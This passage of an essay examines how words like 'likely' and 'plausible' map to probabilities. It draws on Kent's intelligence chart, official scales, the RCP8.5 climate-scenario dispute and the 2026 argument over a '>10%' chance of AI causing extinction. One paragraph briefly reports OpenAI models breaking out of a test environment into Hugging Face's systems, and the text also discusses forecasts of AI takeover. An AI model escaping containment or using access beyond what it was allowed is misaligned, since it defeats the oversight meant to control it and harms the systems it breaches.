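Kent and another Board member, Max Foster, first decided that writers should never modify the word "possible". They wanted to keep it for important outcomes whose odds nobody could estimate, and phrases such as "serious possibility" made this use less clear. When writers could estimate the odds, Kent and Foster wanted each word to stand for a range of numbers.

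Their first chart started from 11 phrases and attached odds to each, which drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support. The second started from the numbers and had only five ranges. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and Kent accepted "likely" as a synonym. "Probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10 points, and had "unlikely" as a synonym. If the Board had used this chart in 1951, the member at 20% would have had to write "probably not" and the member at 80% "probable", and they would have noticed that they disagreed.

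Some of Kent's colleagues resisted. He called them "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself, and admitted that he meant the name to be slightly insulting. One of them replied that Kent was giving language a bogus precision, and that it was handy to use "may well" and "just possible" loosely, as people do in conversation. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. In later experiments, readers departed from official definitions even when they could look them up, which supports his point.

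This was a real argument about how people should use probability words, and the two sides could have had it even if they agreed about every forecast. But they argued openly, by talking about the words. The closest case in Kent's essay to advocating a usage just by using a word is that of "we believe", which became an accepted equivalent of "probably". Kent remembers that General Smith, the head of the CIA, introduced it, and asks who could have told such a man that a phrase he had just written was not permissible. Smith changed the vocabulary by using the phrase, though Kent does not suggest that he was trying to.

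Kent also found a merely verbal difference. Aerial photo interpreters had their own definitions, and what they called "possible" was roughly what he called "probable".

Kent described the difficulty closest to Case 1 in a footnote. An analyst who thinks something important has a 30% chance of being true must call it "unlikely" under the chart. Kent thought this would probably sound more negative than the analyst intended, since a 30% chance of something important is highly significant. Ana would lower the threshold for "likely", but Kent kept it and recommended using a few more words, much as Ben might propose "unlikely, but worth preparing for".

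### Today's official scales

Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. According to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in 1976 with putting percentages in two of its main series of reports. Governments later adopted fixed scales. American analysts must follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. British analysts use the scale in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

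The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes its definitions from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The panel had not updated this framework when Janzwood wrote *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of its use.

| Scale | "Likely" | "Unlikely" | Term for a 60% chance | Term for a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
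| Kent's chart | 63–87% | 20–40% | Chances about even | Almost certainly not |
| US intelligence | 55–80% | 20–45% | Likely | Very unlikely |
| UK intelligence | About 55–75% | About 25–35% | Likely | Highly unlikely |
| IPCC | 66–100% | 0–33% | About as likely as not | Very unlikely |

In Case 2, Ana's credence is 60%, so she could call the catastrophe "likely" in a US or UK intelligence report but not in an IPCC report. In Case 1, both credences are 10%, so Ben is right on every scale.

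The scales also differ at the top. The IPCC's "likely" runs up to 100%, so it includes "very likely" (90–100%), much as "one" can mean "at least one". On the American scale, "likely" stops at 80%, so an analyst who thinks something has a 90% chance must call it "very likely".

An American analyst and an IPCC author who both put the chance of a severe drought at 60% would therefore disagree over whether to call it likely, and they would have to choose a scale to write a joint report.

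They could not settle that choice by learning more about droughts, and in this sense people choose a threshold rather than discover it. But ordinary usage limits which thresholds the drafters of a scale can sensibly choose, though they still have to pick one within those limits. Researchers can discover how readers understand a word, and the UK government says that its terms and ranges match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey published alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and much less on most other expressions. All four scales put "likely" above 50%, so an externalist could say that English rules out Ana's 5% but leaves the choice between 55% and 66% open.

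ODNI also requires analysts to use all the relevant information available to them, so an analyst who followed Ana in Case 3(a) and called a catastrophe likely on the expert arguments alone would break the rules. Analysts must also state how confident they are in the basis for a judgement, in a separate sentence from its likelihood. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to consider assessing a conditional finding and its condition separately. Ana could then write that a catastrophe is "about as likely as not" if the expert arguments are sound (60%), and that they are "unlikely" to be sound (15%). The IPCC's "very unlikely" stops at 10%.

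### Was RCP8.5 "business as usual"?

Climate scientists had a longer and more public argument over RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions that researchers published in 2011 and used in climate models. In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* (May 2026) that modellers distinguish baseline scenarios, which assume no further efforts against climate change, from mitigation scenarios, which assume such efforts. RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of the baselines then available, so most scenarios that assumed no further climate action had lower emissions.

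Many people nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning the most likely future without new policies. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. This confusion about a label could also give people mistaken credences about emissions. Someone who thought "baseline" meant "what we expect" would come to expect emissions to triple, and learning what the modellers meant by the word would correct that expectation.

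A percentile among scenarios is not a probability, because modellers do not draw scenarios at random from all possible futures. Treating it as one anyway would give emissions at least as high as RCP8.5's a 10% chance in a world without new policy. If such a world had a 50% chance, and new policy ruled out emissions that high, the overall chance would be 5%, which is too low to count as "likely" on any of the official scales.

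Critics of RCP8.5 concentrated on the facts. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters urged researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible each year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario the same year, pointing out that the world's cumulative emissions to date had stayed very close to RCP8.5's and arguing that it remained useful for studying risks up to about mid-century.

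The two sides were partly discussing different outcomes. Hausfather and Peters were mainly concerned with emissions in 2100, and Schwalm and colleagues with the total emitted by 2050. A scenario can match the total so far and still be a bad guide to 2100, because emissions decades from now depend on power stations that nobody has built yet. Where the two sides disagreed about the same period, the dispute was over what future emissions would be, and new data on coal and clean energy bear directly on that. The expressivist account suits this part of the argument, because each side was giving reasons to be more or less confident in a future of very high emissions.

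### Dropping the scenario

In April 2026 Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, the design of the scenarios that climate modellers will run for the IPCC's next assessment. They left out emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, saying that such levels "have become implausible" given the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. In May Donald Trump announced that climate experts had admitted that their projections were wrong. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, replied that the revision was regularly scheduled and partly reflected the world's progress in moving away from fossil fuels.

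Other critics said RCP8.5 had never been plausible, so dropping it was no sign of progress. Hausfather and colleagues partly agree, saying that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, even in 2011, but that a doubling was possible and the world is no longer heading for it.

This dispute is partly about what the evidence supported in 2011. Emissions had risen by 30% in the previous decade, or about 2.7% a year. At that rate they would have grown roughly tenfold by 2100, whereas tripling needed only about 1.2% a year, so a reader of those figures could reasonably have thought RCP8.5 cautious. But someone could also have questioned in 2011 how much coal was recoverable, although Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's paper came later. People who weigh these considerations differently have different credences about what would have happened without the changes since 2011, which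 no one can observe.

They may also be relying on different evidence. "RCP8.5 was plausible" can mean that it was plausible given what people knew in 2011, or given everything known now, including how coal use turned out. Two people could agree on both judgements and still argue about whether to call the scenario "no longer plausible" or "never plausible". Their argument would resemble Case 3(a), except that the bodies of evidence come from different years. It would also resemble the question of whether Anthony Fauci's remark that hydroxychloroquine might work was true when he made it. The metalinguistic account explains why anyone would care about the wording, since saying "no longer" credits climate policy and saying "never" credits the scenario's critics.

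The amount of credit also depends on the starting point. RCP8.5 leads to about 4.5°C of warming by 2100 and the new Medium scenario, based on current policies, to about 2.8°C, so progress measured from RCP8.5 is 1.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues start from the average baseline, about 3.5°C, and get 0.7°C. They say nobody knows the true baseline, but they think the average is much easier to justify as a starting point than a scenario near the top of the range.

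### What "plausible" requires of a scenario

Even if everyone agreed about coal, clean energy, policy and what people knew in 2011, they could still disagree about how probable a future must be to count as plausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues use the word for futures with a "non-negligible likelihood" and call plausibility a subjective judgment. They give no probabilities for their scenarios because calculating them requires choices that researchers disagree about.

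How small a chance one can neglect depends on what one is planning. IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* reports that banks and insurers had been using the old high scenarios to test whether they could survive very bad conditions. An insurer might reasonably include a future with a 1% chance in such a test, while a ministry forecasting next decade's electricity demand might reasonably ignore it. If the insurer calls that future plausible and the ministry denies it, their dispute is like Ana and Ben's in Case 1, except that the thresholds are lower and the disputed word is "plausible".

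Hausfather and colleagues report that the Medium scenario has about a 2% chance of 4°C or more of warming by 2100, because scientists are unsure how strongly the climate will respond to emissions. The World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the modelling, says in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming "could still exceed 4°C". Two people who accept the 2% figure for current policies might still disagree about whether 4°C is a plausible result of them. Better data on coal would not settle their disagreement, but agreeing on what the figure is for might.

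Van Vuuren and colleagues also had to choose an evidence base. They asked modellers to leave out the damage that climate change does to farming, the economy and ecosystems, and they judge the scenarios plausible on the assumption that this damage does not occur. Their main reason is that other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate the damage, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. The assumption matters most for the new High scenario, where the damage would be greatest. Someone who took all the evidence into account might find that scenario less plausible, since a badly damaged economy might burn less fuel. The two sides could agree on every fact and differ only over which evidence "plausible" should be relative to. Unlike Ana in Case 3(a), Van Vuuren and colleagues state their assumption, so a careful reader will not mistake their judgement for an overall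 forecast.

The coal question involves both facts and standards. The High scenario uses far more fossil fuel than the world's known reserves, the deposits that companies can extract at today's prices with today's technology. It uses much less than the estimated total resources, which include undiscovered deposits and those not yet worth extracting. Whether prices and technology will make the extra fuel available is a question of fact, but whether a scenario may rely on fuel that nobody can yet extract profitably depends partly on what one wants from a plausible scenario.

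The High scenario has already caused another dispute. Van Vuuren and colleagues designed it to have emissions "as high as plausible", with governments abandoning climate policies, and say it is not business as usual. The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, also describes it as exploratory in his discussion of the new scenarios. But *Fool Us Once* (Pielke, September 2026) accuses Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells of using the new scenarios to smuggle RCP8.5 back into the debate. They had called the scenarios "forecasts" in a newspaper article, and Pielke objected that climate scientists had issued no new forecasts.

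Hausfather and Pielke agree that RCP8.5 is now implausible, so that part of the old argument is over. Pielke's objection to the word "forecasts" is explicitly about how to describe a scenario, and it matters in practice because readers who mistake an exploratory scenario for a forecast, as people did with "business as usual", will expect too much warming. But the two may also disagree about how probable the High scenario is. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect it to be less likely than the mid-range scenarios and leave the question of how likely it is to other researchers.

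## The 2026 dispute over a 10% chance of extinction from AI

In September 2026 an AI researcher published odds, and other people argued for weeks over whether the figure was too high, what outcome it referred to, and whether it was a probability at all. The American officials in 1951 had agreed on a phrase before they compared odds.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human goals), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher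 Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Both men wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, which even someone who puts the chance at one in ten million can accept. Only Hubinger's figure, ">10%", indicated how probable he thought it was, and it is a range that someone with a credence of 11% and someone with a credence of 90% could both sincerely give. It has the form that expressivists give to "likely", except that the threshold is stated.

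Headlines changed the claim from ">10%" to "10%". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also made the deadline about six years earlier, perhaps by confusing Hubinger's "next decade" with Coxon's "end of the decade". If the risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

### What a number settles

If Ana had written "10%" instead of "likely" in Case 1, Ben would have agreed with her. People who keep arguing about a stated number must therefore have different credences, rely on different evidence, have different outcomes or deadlines in mind, or disagree about what should be called a "probability".

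The AI Impacts reader often answered no because the question seemed to be about what is likely. That reader needed a number, since people with the same credence can give different answers. If the reader's credence was 15%, someone else at 15% could have answered yes, either by using a lower threshold or by taking the question to be about possibility, and a count of the answers would have put them on opposite sides. The reader added that most arguments about AI risk are over whether it is below 20% or above 50%. Hubinger's ">10%" is compatible with either, so this reader could not have learned from it which kind of threat Hubinger had in mind.

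Thresholds matter again once people describe the 10% figure in words. Axios reports that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane or a drug. On the American intelligence scale, 10% is "very unlikely". Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, uses the phrase "moderate probabilities of mass extinction" for what he also calls some of the most extreme views of risk. The Irish Times instead told readers that their odds of surviving were almost 90%. These writers could all accept the 10% figure and still argue about whether the danger is "high", which would be Case 1 with a different word.

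### Critics who think the chance is lower

Some replies gave reasons to expect that humanity will survive. In *The contagion of fear* (2026), on the blog The Observation Deck, the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill argues that intelligence alone cannot cause human extinction. Machines would have to act in the physical world, he says, but robots are not yet capable enough to do so, and computers run on equipment that people built and control. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

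These are disagreements of the kind in Case 2. Someone who accepted Cantrill's argument about robots would lower their credence in extinction, whatever words they used for it. The expressivist account explains this part of the exchange, and the metalinguistic account adds nothing to the explanation.

Cantrill also appeals to the astronomer Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. How extraordinary a claim is depends on its starting probability. One reader commented on *ai might kill everyone*, a post whose author puts the chance of doom at a few per cent, that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. That suggests a ten-year extinction risk of one in 100,000, and the reader guesses that the human risk is nearer one in ten million. Raising that estimate to 10% would require evidence about 1.1 million times as probable if extinction is coming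 as if it is not.

Other starting points make the 10% claim look ordinary. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, estimated the chance of extinction from advanced AI by 2070 by comparing it with classes of past events. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them. Leaving aside the different deadline, someone who starts at the lower figure needs evidence about 1,100 times as probable if extinction will happen as if it won't to reach 10%, while someone who starts at the higher figure is already above 10%. So people who agree to base their estimates on past events may still have to argue about which events to use.

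They can also disagree about what an event is evidence of. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Coxon cited the breach as one of his reasons for speaking out. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher, considers it an ordinary security incident and thinks better security is the more attainable place to start. Dinaburg declines to predict the future, so he and Coxon need not have different credences in extinction. But they draw different conclusions from the break-in, whereas Ana and Ben in Case 3 agree on what each part of the evidence supports.

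### Is the figure a probability?

Other critics objected to Hubinger giving any figure at all, and did not offer a lower one. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, says that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. By contrast, epidemiologists forecasting Covid-19 could study populations, earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn about them, but without made-up numbers.

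Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". A forecast of rain rests on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of safety data, but estimates of extinction by AI have no comparable basis. Shendruk thinks averaging experts' estimates does not help, since it only turns many baseless numbers into one. For support, Shendruk quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and argue that forecasters have no special knowledge or models that would make their hunches about extinction better than anyone else's.

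Are these critics negotiating over the word "probability", or do they have a view about what it is rational to believe?

Gold gives good reason to think that the dispute is a metalinguistic negotiation. People use "probability" in two established senses. It can mean a frequency, so that rain should fall on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster says 30%, or it can mean a degree of belief. Gold grants that Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, and that such figures are useful for comparing and revising beliefs. Hubinger never claimed that it was a frequency. So the two could agree that there is no frequency to report and that Hubinger's degree of belief is above 10%, and Gold would still want him to stop giving the number, because most listeners assume that it is an expert estimate.

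Plunkett and Sundell's biologist and chef are in a similar position, since they too have two sound definitions and must ask which one suits the setting. On this reading, Gold wants numerical probabilities stated in public only when there is data behind them, while Hubinger, just by posting one, goes along with the looser practice of his field. They disagree about what "probability" measures, not about a threshold, so their dispute is closer to the one about "athlete" than to Case 1. But Gold, like Kent's colleagues, openly discusses what a stated probability implies, rather than only conveying a view by using the word.

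The case for the other answer is that changing the word would not end the argument. Suppose that Hubinger had written, "If I could collect the winnings, I would pay a little over ten cents for a ticket that paid a dollar if AI killed everyone." This contains no percentage and no word for probability, but Shendruk could still object that nothing makes ten cents a better price than one cent or fifty. The complaint is that nobody is entitled to so definite a credence without data or a tested model. That is a claim about rational belief, and its truth does not depend on whether English has a word for probability.

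People who hold this view often call the uncertainty "Knightian", after the economist Frank Knight, meaning that it is too deep to put odds on. Someone might respond by adopting a range, such as Freitas Groff's 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Hubinger's 10% lies inside that range, so this person would neither accept nor reject what he wrote, like Khoo's agnostic, who disputes the believer's claim without thinking it false. An expressivist can also describe this as a conflict between someone whose credence is above 10% and someone who refuses to settle on any credence.

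Shendruk's objection fits the second answer better, because it applies however the claim is worded. Gold's objection is a mixture. Much of it concerns what the public will infer, and it would lose most of its force among forecasters. But Hubinger had already marked the figure as his own opinion by writing "I personally think", and that did not satisfy Gold, who says that the number has no evidence behind it. That claim is too strong if it means more than that nobody has observed a frequency. Freitas Groff's comparisons are evidence, though they are weak and point in different directions. Shendruk uses the same kind of comparison when pointing out that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong.

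People who must decide what to do about AI also cannot avoid the question by refusing to give a number. Anyone who weighs costs against benefits and rejects a precaution is acting as though the probability is too low to justify it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) is too uncertain to defend any particular estimate but still reasons with probabilities, and he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million (0.001 × over 8 billion).

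That result is the same whether the risk starts at 5% or 30%, so one can accept it without choosing between them. It depends on the 0.1, though, and nobody has a record for that figure either. The result would also be impossible if the commenter who guessed one in ten million were right, because removing the entire risk would then save only about 800 lives in expectation. Gowers does not need a precise estimate, but he does need some confidence that the risk is far above one in ten million.

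### What listeners hear

Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, addresses the defence usually made of people like Hubinger, that a probability only reports the speaker's own state of mind. Valentine accepts that among people used to such figures, "a 20% chance that AI kills everyone" means something like "unlikely but far from impossible". But the public mostly hears probabilities from rain forecasts, surgeons and polls, so people assume that an expert has reached the figure by some well-understood procedure. If a financial adviser told you that your savings had a 0.05% chance of disappearing, and later admitted to having guessed, you would be angry even if the guess was sincere.

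The defence has another weakness. As Khoo's example about rain suggests, it sounds odd to say "No" to someone who has only reported a credence. If Hubinger had only reported his, his critics could have rejected little except his sincerity, which few of them doubted. They treated him as advising the public to share his credence, and one would repair Huvenes's account of why people say "No" by interpreting speakers in this way.

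Cantrill thinks that this gives experts a special duty. As a student, he and some friends told a room full of people working on term papers that a computer virus was spreading through their machines. The others panicked, and some later refused to believe it had been a prank. Cantrill concludes that the public has to trust experts, and that fear spreads more easily than any evidence that follows it. He is objecting to careless speech, and the objection would apply even to a well-founded figure if the speaker did not explain it.

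Removing the number also causes problems. Valentine suggests saying there is "a small but serious chance" that AI kills everyone, but admits that this loses the actual estimate. The phrase is also very close to the "serious possibility" of 1951, for which Kent's colleagues gave odds from 20% to 80%. Gold's advice to warn people without numbers has the same problem, because listeners must guess the speaker's threshold. The fullest alternative Valentine offers is to give a number while saying that there are no good models, that researchers disagree on background assumptions, and that the speaker would give 20% if forced to choose. But people rarely quote such a long statement in full, and the loss of the ">" from Hubinger's post suggests that they would not do so here.

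Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that exchanging such estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation, whether or not they are accurate. He describes planners at a computer company who forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think about what form it would take. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not have foreseen laptops. Similarly, two people who agree on 10% may have nothing useful to tell a government until they say how the catastrophe would happen.

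### What "doom" includes

According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents the same 25% as his estimate of human extinction. Extinction is only one way things could go really badly, so his credence in it may be much lower. Freitas Groff's comparisons, for example, gave an average of at most about 4% for extinction, but at least 16% for advanced AI gaining control over what are now human resources.

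Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could possibly be as bad as extinction. He divides risk into a hazard, the people or things exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. He finds that people who warn about AI leave the hazard and the vulnerability vague. If someone uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone, the immediate hazard is the virus. Without AI, people might have made the same virus somewhat later, in which case the remedy is better public health and rules against making such viruses, whoever or whatever designs them.

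Differences over what counts as extinction "from AI" can produce a merely verbal dispute even between people who use numbers. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on a 6% chance that people will kill everyone with an AI-designed virus, and a separate 4% chance that AI systems will do so on their own initiative. If Ana counts both outcomes and Ben counts only the second, she will say 10% and he will say 4%. They have the same credences, so the argument should end once they list the outcomes.

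Others deliberately change the subject. In *P(doom)*, under the heading "What Is Doom?", Ronacher (2026) worries mainly about what AI does to people outside the companies that build it, and much less about anyone using a model to build a nuclear weapon. This need not conflict with Hubinger's estimate. A person who says the real danger is something else may be proposing that "doom" should include that danger, or may simply be asking for attention to a different problem.

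### Gaps that remain when everyone defines the terms

The Forecasting Research Institute had already run a study that removed most of these confusions, and the 250-fold gap that Lohn discussed comes from it. The study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), brought together 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

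The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The participants shared a definition and a deadline, they had no word like "likely" to argue over, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Credal conflict is the only plausible explanation of a gap that large. Even if the skeptics did not mean such small numbers literally, a skeptic who meant 1% would still be far from 20%.

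Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The median was 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. The skeptics expected much the same troubles, but far later. Their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. So the same skeptic could say both "AI will probably be a disaster" and "AI will almost certainly not destroy us this century."

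The participants still argued about words, though not about the forecast. One skeptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because the label went to the other group, although this skeptic was also concerned about the risk. The two groups had already exchanged their credences and were disputing how to use "concerned", as the metalinguistic account predicts. A third skeptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since both were "too damn high". People whose credences differ by a factor of 25 may therefore agree on the word and on the policy, which is the reverse of Case 1.

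The forecasts are from 2023, and AI has improved enormously since, but more recent estimates from forecasters are still well below Hubinger's. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a panel of experts gave a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched in September 2026, on which several leading AI models research the risks and update their forecasts every week. Harford reports that these forecasts give AI less than a 0.5% chance of killing about a billion people by 2030 and less than a 5% chance by 2050.

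| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 2036 | More than 10% |
| Skeptics in 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group in 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Expert panel | AI-related catastrophe | 2050 | 2% |
| AI models | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Less than 5% |

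Some of these figures are comparable even though they are for different outcomes. Everyone's death by 2036 would also be a catastrophe by 2050, so to be consistent, the panel's estimate for it can be at most 2%, and the models' estimate must be below 5%. Hubinger's estimate is more than 10%. These figures conflict whatever words people use, unless Hubinger's is an inside view and his overall judgement is much lower, which he did not say.

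The dashboard provides part of the forecasting record that Gold and Shendruk ask for. Its questions include smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, and Harford points out that people can observe those and learn something about larger ones. But that inference depends on an assumption about how the chance of a thousand deaths relates to the chance of eight billion. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that researchers still need to find out how far this success extends to unusual ones.

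A good record on other subjects may not be the right qualification either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. This is a reason to give the skeptics' dates less weight, but it is weaker evidence about the danger itself, since a forecaster could be wrong about how fast AI will improve and right that people will keep it under control.
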